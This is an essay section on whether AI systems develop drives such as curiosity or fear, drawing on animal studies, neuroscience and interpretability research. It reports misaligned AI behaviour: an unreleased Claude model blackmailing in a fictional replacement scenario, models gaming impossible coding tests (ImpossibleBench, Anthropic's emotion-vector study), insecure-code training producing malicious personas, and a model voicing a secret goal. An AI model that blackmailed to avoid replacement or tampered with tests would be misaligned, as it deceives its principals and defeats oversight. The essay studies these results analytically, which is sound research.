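The simplest way to choose between two explanations is to find a situation where they predict different behaviour. Blocking the way to the garden did this for the three robots, and offering an equally good successor did it in the replacement example. Marder's laboratory did something similar with living nerve circuits by warming them. Circuits from different crabs kept up much the same rhythm over a wide range of temperatures. Above about 23 °C, the rhythm broke down in different ways in different animals. The circuits had presumably differed all along, but nobody could have seen this from the rhythm at normal temperatures.

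Testing behaviour in a new situation helps only if someone has thought of an explanation that the result would rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so no such test can distinguish between them.

Researchers can learn more if they can change an agent's internals. Suppose an engineer finds the values the sheltering robot stores for being dry and being wet. Wet is worth 0 in all three versions. Dry is worth 1 in the rational version, whose planner picks the higher value, and −1 in the anti-rational version, whose planner picks the lower. In the hard-wired version, dry is also worth 0, and the robot ignores both values. The engineer then changes only the value for being wet.

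| Robot | Before any change | Value of being wet set to 2 | Value of being wet set to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | shelters | stays in the rain | shelters |
| Anti-rational | shelters | shelters | stays in the rain |
| Hard-wired | shelters | shelters | shelters |

The two changes are enough to tell all three robots apart, which would be impossible by watching alone. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because their observer knows only the agent's policy, while the engineer here learns how the policy depends on something inside the robot.

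We could run the same kind of test on a curious agent by removing whatever seems to represent the usefulness of information. A planner would then stop investigating, while an agent that values novelty for its own sake would continue. If the agent stopped, we would still need to check that the change hadn't just broken its ability to explore.

Researchers already intervene in real networks. Anthropic's team tested its explanations of Claude's behaviour by suppressing or activating parts of the network and checking whether the output changed as expected. Such tests are much better evidence than a plausible diagram, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour. Researchers also have an advantage over biologists because they can run a model many times from exactly the same starting point, changing one thing each time.

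The methods still have serious limits. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their tracing technique gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The technique worked on a simplified copy of the model that left out some of what the real one does. A motive is probably harder to trace than the addition of two numbers, which is a brief task with a known answer, because a motive might affect thousands of decisions and have no clear location in the network. The engineer in the robot example knew which stored number was the value of being wet, but nobody labels such quantities in a trained language model, and it may not contain a single stored reward that anyone could find and change.

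## When evolution or training produces drives rather than calculation

Since researchers can't yet identify a network's motives from its internals, they also have to ask what kind of mind its training is likely to produce. Evolution produced animals with hunger, fear and curiosity. Whether training will produce similar drives depends partly on whether it works under the constraints that made drives useful to animals.

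### Why evolution relies on drives

Natural selection uses very little information. An animal makes countless decisions, but selection depends only on how many descendants the animal leaves. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen compares this to running a business for years when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner can't tell from a bankruptcy whether the problem was the accountant or the choice of city. Across many companies, good decisions become more common among the survivors, but very slowly.

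An animal that learns within its own lifetime needs faster feedback, and drives provide it. Pain and hunger respond within seconds or hours to things that affected survival over many generations. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution gave people a separate desire for hot meals, when it could in principle have given them a single desire for descendants and let them pursue hot meals for that reason alone. The single desire would have been useless to babies and anyone else who didn't know how food affects fertility.

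Animals also can't inherit what their parents learned. The human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes of information, far too little to store the strengths of the brain's hundred trillion or so connections. Even a much larger genome wouldn't help, because nothing copies a parent's skills into it. Each generation starts again with a body, some reflexes and some drives that steer its learning.

Thinking also uses a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Calculation takes time too, and a gazelle that stopped to estimate the chance that a rustle in the grass was a lion might be killed before it finished. Running from every rustle wastes some energy but requires almost no thought.

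### Play, and what copying changes

Even in animals, curiosity is useful only under certain conditions, which Gwern lists in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. The environment has to contain surprises that evolution couldn't prepare the animal for, but not so many that learning is pointless. The animal has to be able to remember what it finds and act on it, which rules out plants. It also has to live long enough for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the drawbacks. This last condition also applied to the agent with two levers, which needed at least three pulls for trying the unknown lever to be worthwhile. Gwern thinks the same condition explains why the young are more curious than the old.

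He uses play to show how different the conditions can be for a machine. A clumsy kitten that pounces is practising the hunting it will need to survive as an adult. It has to practise because its mother can't copy her trained brain into it. Engineers who build robot cats can copy a trained network into every new body. The bodies will differ slightly, but the engineers can prepare the network by training it in simulations where the limbs respond a little differently each time. It then needs only seconds or minutes to adjust, while a kitten needs at least half a year to become a competent hunter. OpenAI used this kind of training for a robotic hand, and DeepMind used it for small football-playing robots.

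Copies that share their experience can also divide up the exploring. Suppose 100 copies of the lever agent take turns, with one pull each, and care only about the group's total. If they all play safe, they get 500. If the first copy tries the unknown lever and tells the others what it found, they can expect

3 + 6.5 × 99 = 646.5.

The group does much better, although no member has enough pulls to justify exploring for its own benefit. Someone who watched any of the other 99 copies would see an agent that never tries anything uncertain.

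Gwern also describes populations that explore by a version of Thompson sampling. Each copy draws one theory of the world at random and acts as if it were true. With the levers, about 30 of the 100 copies would act as if they knew that the unknown lever gives a reward, and the rest as if they knew that it doesn't. Each copy would look like a fanatic, and some might destroy themselves acting on their theory, but the others would learn from the result. This would be too dangerous for an animal that has one life and can't pass on its memories. Copies that can pass on what they learn might have little use for a survival instinct either.

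These advantages depend on the copies sharing what they learn. A robot on a distant planet that has lost contact with Earth is in much the same position as an animal. Language models are somewhere in between. Millions of people can use copies of the same model, but the copies usually don't learn from one another's conversations, though developers can use those conversations to train a later version.

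### Shortcuts and early learning

Computing power is limited too, so machines also benefit from shortcuts. Gwern's example is PILCO, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. PILCO can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in about ten attempts, while more standard methods may still struggle after 10,000. But the amount of computation it needs grows so quickly that it can't handle problems much harder than this one.

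Training can do some of the calculation in advance. In a maze with two arms, where the food occasionally switches sides, an ideal agent would track the probability that the food is on each side and plan through every possible sequence of results. A network trained in many such mazes might learn simply to switch sides after a few failures, which does the same job with much less computation. This shows why training might favour a stored answer over a calculation, though the rule isn't a drive, because it doesn't make the agent want to switch.

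Some stored answers resemble drives. In 2018, DeepMind researchers trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. The aim was to win, but a single result per match was too little to learn from, so the agents also received internal rewards for events during the game, such as capturing a flag. A slower process replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. Selection for winning thus gradually changed the internal rewards too, much as selection for leaving descendants shaped animal appetites. However, the designers had set up both the internal rewards and the selection process, so the experiment shows that drive-like rewards can help training but does not show that a network will develop them unprompted.

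A curiosity drive may be necessary early in training, because a system that knows almost nothing can't plan its own learning as a superintelligence can. A reader who raised this objection under Soares's post argued that curiosity lets a system improve through free self-play, and expected powerful AIs to be curious by default. In another online discussion, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, made a similar argument. He thinks a reinforcement learner in a complex environment needs some form of curiosity reward to train successfully, and points out that even very simple animals seem to have one.

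In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that people will design most of the learning algorithm themselves, and he prefers to compare the genome to the code they write. On this view, an AI would have a curiosity drive because programmers added it after finding that the system learned badly without it.

Byrnes considers a curiosity drive in an AI dangerous. An AI that was curious about how people behave when they are on fire might feel torn about rescuing someone on fire. But he thinks developers could plausibly turn the drive off once the system was intelligent enough to seek information for a purpose, as a person might read a very boring book because it will help with a project. Someone replied that an AI without curiosity would miss important details when its situation changed. Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs an innate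 urge to protect its queen, although DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the queen's importance from experience.

AlphaZero also had no curiosity reward at the start of its training, when it played at random. Its designers added random variation to its choices, and every game ended in a result, so it got feedback no matter how badly it played. An early curiosity drive is most useful where random attempts almost never succeed.

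### Who does the early exploring

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is a well-known example of this problem. The player has to climb ladders and jump over a rolling skull to fetch a key before scoring a single point. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program played many other games as well as people do, but scored nothing on this one. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI gave an agent a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens, and the agent beat the average human score.

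Other researchers at OpenAI did much better that year without a novelty bonus, by training an agent with a recording of one person playing the game. The agent began near the end of the recording, where the next points were close, and practised from earlier and earlier moments until it could play from the start. It reached 74,500 points, compared with an average of about 8,000 for the agent with the bonus. Another program, Go-Explore, kept a list of the places it had reached, returned to one of them and tried random actions from there. It averaged more than 40,000 points. Its designers made it favour places it had rarely visited, but it didn't get a reward for finding new ones.

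So something has to do the early exploring, but the agent that learns from it doesn't need a drive to explore. In these cases, a human player and a search program did the exploring. The language model that Rentschler and Roberts trained also learned to explore from actions that a program had chosen at random. Gwern thinks human data may reduce the need for such a drive even further, since people have already recorded themselves trying an enormous number of things.

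Gwern also points out that GPT-4 did well without built-in bodily drives, and says that designs with such drives, such as DeepMind's Agent57, never seem to go anywhere. This undersells Agent57, which used novelty rewards and in 2020 became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. Novelty rewards may also be more useful when developers want a system to discover things that no human has found, because there will be no recording to learn from.

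### People who cannot feel pain

People who lack a drive provide a rough test of whether intelligence can replace it. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* (2024) describes a Turkish boy who has never been able to feel pain. At 15 months, he burned his face, neck and body with hot liquid, apparently without pain. His comprehension was normal for his age, but he bit himself and knocked his head, and he fractured his skull several times.

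In a related condition, people can't feel pain or temperature and don't sweat. According to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain With Anhidrosis* (2025), they can still feel touch and sense where their limbs are, yet they often lose fingers and damage their joints. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* (2011) attributes many of their wounds to curiosity. Gwern had warned of much the same combination of curiosity without pain, because injuring oneself is highly novel and curiosity seeks novelty.

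*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) reports that nearly 20 percent of children with this condition used to die before the age of three. People who can't sweat can die of overheating, so we can't attribute all these deaths to the lack of pain. Survival has improved with earlier diagnosis and closer monitoring. Parents and doctors can apparently make up for some of the missing pain by looking for injuries the child doesn't notice. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes people can protect a machine during its early learning, but it also suggests that a young child's intelligence isn't enough to keep the child safe without pain.

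Adults with leprosy are a better test, because most of them grew up feeling pain normally and know what fire does. The surgeon Paul Brand treated such patients when most doctors believed that leprosy made flesh rot away. He saw them walk on badly wounded feet and put their hands into live coals without flinching (Hektoen International, 2017). He came to suspect that the disease had destroyed their sense of pain, so that they neglected small injuries, which became infected. The International Leprosy Association credits him with pioneering the view that the loss of fingers and toes could be prevented.

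Brand later tried to build a substitute for pain, a story Gwern retells from *Pain* (1993), Brand's memoir with Philip Yancey. Brand's team developed gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the harm would come later. The team then added electric shocks, but patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

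The warnings gave these patients much of the information that pain provides, but the patients still didn't change what they did. This is good evidence that pain motivates people in a way that knowledge alone often doesn't. People can also feel pain without its urgency. Some people who take morphine after an injury say that the pain is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it.

Gwern explains the urgency as a check on bad planning. A mind that felt only pleasure as it ran across burning sand, because running was part of its plan to reach water, would have no signal to stop if there were no water. Real pain keeps counting against the plan whatever the planner believes, and the planner can't turn it off.

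A machine may need such a check without needing pain. Brand's patients wanted to finish what they were doing, and their concern about future injuries was too weak to stop them. A planner that gives future damage its full weight would respond to a simple warning. If its forecasts are unreliable, engineers can add a safeguard that it can't override, such as a switch that cuts power to an overheating motor. Even people can use methods of preventing injury that don't rely on an unpleasant signal. The UCT News article *Dr Sudesh Sivarasu* describes a later glove that records pressure on a numb hand during tasks such as cutting wood, so the wearer can see where ulcers are likely to form and take precautions.

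### Frontal damage and the gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed in his somatic marker hypothesis that the body learns to react to options that turned out well or badly before, and that these feelings help people choose. He based the hypothesis on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Many of them did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions in their lives.

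In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes asking one such patient to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The patient listed reasons for and against each date for almost half an hour. When Damasio finally suggested one, the patient simply agreed. He apparently had no feeling of "good enough" to make him stop calculating. But on his way to the laboratory earlier, he had calmly steered through a patch of ice where another driver had panicked, braked and skidded off the road.

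Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested the hypothesis with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw 100 cards from four decks. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck.

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses over ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
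| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy participants started with decks A and B but gradually moved to C and D, while the patients kept choosing the losing decks. Bechara and colleagues also measured tiny changes in sweating, and found that healthy participants reacted before drawing from a risky deck, while the patients did not. The researchers concluded that unconscious feelings guide people to the right choice before they know why it is right.

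In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this conclusion. Bechara's team had asked participants only what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland instead asked specific questions, such as how much each deck would win or lose on average. Early in the game, people already knew which decks were better, so ordinary knowledge was enough to explain their choices. Bechara and colleagues replied that emotion could also influence conscious decisions. Maia and McClelland answered that they had tried only to show that choices in the task could be explained without the hypothesis, not to refute it.

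Later evidence mostly supports them on this point. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) measured players' sweating and asked them about the decks after every ten cards. They found that learning followed knowledge, not differences in bodily reactions to good and bad choices.

It is still unclear why the patients did badly. The losing decks pay off at first, so players have to learn to abandon them. *Stochastic model predicts evolving preferences in the Iowa gambling task* (2014) suggests that the damage may make this difficult, or may affect working memory. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the large losses came early, and patients with this damage then did about as well as healthy people. However, *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (2025) describes an older version of the task in which losses came first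 and rewards later. The patients still chose badly, which Bechara's team took as a sign that they were insensitive to the future.

Even healthy people aren't especially far-sighted in this task. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data and found that participants who got Bechara's questions took 27 of their 100 cards from the losing deck B and 28 from the profitable deck D. Deck B wins nine times out of ten, and for many people these frequent wins seem to make up for the rare large loss. Chiu and colleagues conclude that people probably use no far-sighted strategy in this task. This seems too strong, since participants still took about 59 cards from the two profitable decks.

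Even if Damasio is right about humans, damage to a brain that evolved to decide with the help of feelings shows how much that brain relies on them, not that every decision-maker needs them. A simple program could find the profitable decks by adding up wins and losses. The patient with the two dates is more relevant to AI, because every planner needs some way to stop deliberating. A machine could do this with a time limit, or by estimating whether further thought is worth the time.

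### Would a capable agent give up its drives?

Whether an AI would swap a curiosity drive for a calculation, as Yudkowsky and Soares think it might, depends on what it values. Suppose the lever agent from earlier, which gets a reward of 3 for trying something new, has one pull left and can delete this reward before choosing. If it keeps the reward, it will try the unknown lever, which yields 3 on average. If it deletes the reward, it will pull the known lever and get 5. An agent that cares only about what the levers yield, and experiences the drive for novelty as a nuisance, will therefore delete the reward. An agent that values novelty for its own sake will keep it, because it also counts the 3 for novelty and so expects a total of 6 rather than 5.

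People make both kinds of choice. Many take drugs that suppress their appetite because they see their hunger as an obstacle to being healthy. Far fewer would want to lose all pleasure in food, and some plan entire holidays around restaurants, using calculation to serve a drive rather than replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention birth control, which lets people satisfy desires that evolved because they led to children, without having children. Intelligence has thus often helped people pursue what they already wanted. This is limited evidence about AI, though, because people can't freely rewrite their own brains.

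Even an agent that saw its drive only as a tool would have to be sure, before giving it up, that the drive's replacement was better. Brand's patients switched off the shocks that got in the way of what they wanted to do, so they had no warning just when they were doing something dangerous. A superintelligence might reliably know when it no longer needs a drive, but a less capable system could also discard one for an immediate gain, and a cautious system might keep it as a safeguard.

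Further training could also remove a drive without the agent choosing anything, but only if the drive lowered the agent's reward in training. A drive that was harmless in training could survive. Yudkowsky and Soares describe something like this in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They imagine an AI that came to want its code to use memory elegantly because this helped with some other goal. The AI has outgrown that goal, but training has already made it care about elegant memory use. They also concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, they write that a well-functioning mind keeps an instrumental goal only as long as it is useful. A strategy that an agent still pursues after that has become either a terminal goal or a habit.

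### Stand-in goals

Training can produce the wrong goal when two things always occur together. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level with obstacles. During training, the agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

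During training, reaching the end had always meant reaching the coin, so the reward couldn't teach the agent to prefer one to the other. When the agent was trained with the coin moved in just 2 percent of levels, it ignored the coin much less often. The experiment doesn't show that the agent wanted to reach the end, since a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

Another of their games is closer to the case Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training, there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key was always a good idea. In the test, there were more keys than chests, and the agent kept collecting keys even when it had more than it could use. Keys had been useful only for opening chests, but the agent acted as if they were valuable in themselves.

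Language models can make a similar mistake with software tests. Developers often train models to write code by rewarding them when the code passes automatic tests. Code that passes usually does what the user asked for. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini changed the tests so that they contradicted the written description of the task. A model could then pass only by ignoring the description or tampering with the tests. In one version based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the time.

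This resembles CoinRun, with the tests in place of the end of the level, and it fits the suspicion that training gives models something like a drive to complete tasks. But stricter instructions greatly reduced the cheating, which would be surprising if GPT-5 valued passing tests above everything else. It may make tests pass out of a habit that a clear instruction can override, or it may assume that users want this. The second explanation would be much less plausible if a model kept tampering with the tests after learning that nobody would ever run them.

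## Whether models trained on human text acquire human drives

The CoinRun agent that kept running to the right had learned only from the game and its rewards. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, often while they were curious, frightened or desperate. The strong claim that an AI is unlikely to have human-like drives depends on the premise that learning from such text doesn't favour human-like mechanisms, so language models are the hardest case for that claim.

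### Predicting fear and acting on it

To predict what a frightened character will do next, a language model needs some knowledge about fear. A poker player uses the same kind of knowledge, without being afraid himself, when he notices an opponent's trembling hands and guesses that fear will make her fold.

A poker player can predict what an opponent will do without doing it himself. When a language model works as an assistant, however, it predicts what the assistant would write next, and that prediction is what the assistant writes. If the model predicts that an assistant in this position would panic, it writes a panicked response. Whatever the model uses to represent fear in a character could therefore also steer its own conduct.

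A language model might have only knowledge about fear, which it uses when a text requires it, or it might have a state that affects its decisions much as fear affects a person's. Actors can play fear in either way. One may work out how a frightened man moves and speaks without feeling afraid. Another may work himself into something close to real fear and still be snapping at stagehands in the interval. The audience may see no difference between the two performances.

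### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such states inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote short stories about a character who feels that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics.

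The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the network. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. They call the result an emotion vector. The vector for desperation, for example, is a pattern of activity typical of stories about desperation.

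To test whether such a vector responds only to emotional words, the researchers wrote a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another message, the user feels great and asks for more. The "terrified" vector was more active when this user had taken 8,000 milligrams than when they had taken 1,000. The user expressed no fear in either case, so the vectors apparently respond to what a situation means.

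The model's representations of emotions also resemble human emotions in how they relate to one another. They differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, and also in how intense it is, and both correlate with people's own ratings (0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this very surprising, since much simpler programs that process words might show a similar structure. They also expect the model to represent hunger and tiredness, although it has no body. A psychology textbook contains the same information about emotions without having any. Finding a representation of a drive in a model therefore doesn't show whether the model has that drive or only knows about it.

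To test whether the vectors affect the model's behaviour, the researchers used steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it processes text. They first had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity a score like a chess player's rating. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, this would raise the activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50 to about 77 percent. Steering with "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points.

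### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The researchers also returned to the 2025 blackmail scenario, a fictional ethical dilemma mentioned in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read other people's desperate emails, and then during the model's own reasoning. It peaked as the model noted that it had seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, and returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

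Steering showed that the vector can influence the decision to blackmail. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a commentary by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), reports a blackmail rate of 72 percent when the researchers steered the model towards desperation and away from calm, and 0 percent when they steered it the other way. The released version of the model rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

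The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failure and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in the tests. Its activity subsided once the tests passed. Across a set of such tasks, steering towards desperation increased cheating, and steering towards calm reduced it.

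When the researchers reduced calm, the model cheated more and filled its reasoning with outbursts in capital letters. When they increased desperation, cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning sometimes still read as composed and methodical. In those cases, nobody could have told from the text that something like desperation was influencing the model. The claim that a behaviour doesn't reveal the drive behind it is usually used to warn against seeing human-like states where there are none, but it also means that observers can miss such states when they are present.

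A moderate increase in the anger vector made blackmail more common, but a large increase led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A furious person might do that, but a planner trying to avoid replacement would not. Reducing the "nervous" vector also led to more blackmail, as if nervousness had been holding the model back.

These experiments show what steering with the vectors can do, but not how much desperation contributed to the original 22 percent. Steering might also make the model continue a story about a desperate character, since the "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. But the model also cheated while writing composed text that didn't sound desperate at all, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

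The results are also poor evidence for a survival drive. The same vector became active when software tests failed and when a long coding session was using up its token allowance, although nobody was threatening to replace the model in either case. The vector seems to respond to running out of time or options, which would matter just as much to an agent that cared only about finishing its task.

### Having a concept and having an emotion

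Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly represents emotions, and the steering experiments are good evidence that these representations can change its behaviour. It is much less clear that they play the same role in the model as a whole as emotions play in a person.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves in ways modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and that its representations of emotions produce this behaviour. They stress that this does not imply the model feels anything, and that its mechanisms may be quite unlike those in a brain. In particular, they found no lasting activity that keeps track of the assistant's mood. The emotion representations mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the current phrase or the next one. While Claude writes a story, they reflect the characters' emotions, and at the end they may again reflect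 Claude's own reactions. The model can still use earlier parts of a conversation, so it might keep track of an emotion that way.

Goldenberg and Gross don't think this amounts to functional emotion. One of their objections is that brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. Brain activity during fear varies between people and occasions, so a single stable vector for fear seems more like a concept than an emotion. This objection is fairly weak, because the researchers who computed the vectors averaged the model's activity across 1,200 stories to get each one. They would have ended up with one vector per emotion however much the activity varied between stories.

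Goldenberg and Gross's more serious objection is that they see nothing in Claude like the changes fear produces in people. When people become afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster, they remember threatening details better and their bodies prepare to act. These changes last for a while and fade when the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross point out that the structure of Claude's computation is fixed, and argue that the vectors influence its output just as any other feature of the context would.

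A language model's structure is fixed, but its processing could still change. How much the model draws on each earlier part of a text depends on its activity at that moment, so its attention could narrow in some sense. Anthropic's experiments mostly measured what the model wrote and chose, but researchers could also check whether activating the "afraid" vector makes the model draw more on threatening sentences and deliberate more briefly before it acts. Goldenberg and Gross would accept this kind of evidence. They don't require a body or conscious feelings, and they think that even a group of people can have a collective emotion.

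Their approach is close to functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, regardless of what it is made of. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) uses this view to argue that language models may already think. But she adds that sharing one mental state with humans doesn't make the rest of a mind human. She expects that what people find salient, how good or bad things seem to them, and which goals they pursue depend on human neurophysiology. If so, a model could reason about danger as people do without caring about it in the same way.

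Research on Claude may not reveal much about human emotion either. The comment *how emotions affect llms*, from Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in brains from those in a language model.

The emotion vectors weaken the strong claim for today's language models, because Claude acquired at least some mechanisms from human text that can push it towards an action without new information about whether the action is useful. That is roughly what a drive does. The vectors don't weaken the safer prediction that no AI will have the exact human emotion.

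### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, offer a general explanation of why a language model might behave like a person. In its initial training on text, the model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network itself, but reasonable to ask what the Assistant wants, just as we can ask what a character in a novel wants.

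One theory predicts that training a language model on a response will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model also expressed a desire to harm people. This would be surprising if the model had learned only a bad programming habit, but the theory can explain it, because a person who secretly puts security holes in other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious.

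The same training didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it on request doesn't imply malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play. Evidence from inside GPT-4o also supports this explanation. A pattern of activity that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

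If the Assistant is a human-like character, human analogies should often predict what it does. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as though it was panicking while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did. People also think less clearly when they panic, and Gemini's developers had no obvious reason to reward this behaviour.

However, human text also contains people's ideas about machines. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it, including an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. Claude completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a standard example of what an AI wants in stories about AI takeover. If such stories also explain why some models resist replacement, those models learned to do so from fiction about machines and did not acquire the human fear of death. *A Case for Model Persona Research* allows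 for this by suggesting that some personas may be partly specific to AI, while others may be human-like, so that we can use what we know about people to understand them.

Models also make mistakes that few people would make. They have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has denied that 3 + 5 is 8 and then immediately corrected itself. Marks and colleagues blame the network's limited ability to play its character, much as a novelist who knows little physics might give a brilliant scientist a foolish line. This is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and any other behaviour can be blamed on the network playing its character badly. The experiment in which users asked for insecure code is better evidence, because the training could easily have had the same effect as it did when users hadn't asked for it.

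### Who does the acting

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to conclude that an AI has human traits just because it imitates humans well. The If Anyone Builds It page *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* argues that imitating people is a problem like any other, and that an AI doesn't need to be human-like to solve it. The page also warns against mechanomorphism, the opposite mistake of assuming an AI must be rigid or cold because it is a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest asking instead what an AI would have to do to succeed. For instance, the best way to predict a strong chess program's next move is to look for the move most likely to win.

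Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good imitation doesn't prove similarity. But Anthropic's researchers had more evidence than imitation, since they changed the model's internal activity and observed what happened. Asking what leads to success would not have predicted that a model steered towards anger would give up its leverage, or that Gemini would panic over a video game. For current models, an analogy with people can sometimes give the better prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with far more capable systems, for which asking what leads to success might work better.

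Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure whether understanding the Assistant is enough to understand the whole system. They describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature, called a shoggoth, that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. At the other, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals.

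A third possibility is that the network has learned a simple rule for choosing between characters. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems to lose interest, until one of them holds the user's attention. None of the characters would care about keeping the user there, but the system as a whole would act as if it did, so it would have something like a drive that nobody could find by studying the Assistant's personality.

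The evidence doesn't clearly favour any of these views. Outside its usual conversations, a trained model still behaves much like one that only predicts text. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model is a shoggoth pursuing its own goals everywhere.

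But the Assistant's preferences do seem to spread beyond its role. In one test, a user promises to flip a coin and give the Assistant either a harmless question about dice (heads) or a request to help poison a city's water supply (tails). The text breaks off just before the result, so Claude has to predict the user's words, and the Assistant's character should not affect how the coin lands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the text with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Before its later training, the same model typically gave the two results about equal odds across many versions of the test.

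### Reinforcement learning and the inherited character

Developers now train language models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which might gradually replace the character that the models inherit from human text with something less human. Programs such as AlphaZero show that reinforcement learning alone can produce a system that pursues a goal very effectively without any human character.

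Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that language models will stay closer to their origins. First, later training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, though the evidence for this is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training data, which suggests that later training adds little. In another, small models seemed to acquire new abilities when researchers trained them on difficult chess puzzles. Second, a model that can already simulate helpful, knowledgeable people can do well in later training by reusing that ability, which is probably easier than developing a new way to pursue goals.

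Studies of networks before and after this later training partly support the idea of reuse. In one study, less than 1 percent of the features that researchers identified were specific to the model after later training. But Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to recognise than new ones, which would make the inheritance look more complete than it is. The emotion vectors also date largely from the initial training, though according to Anthropic, later training made Claude Sonnet 4.5's "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active, and its "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" vectors less active.

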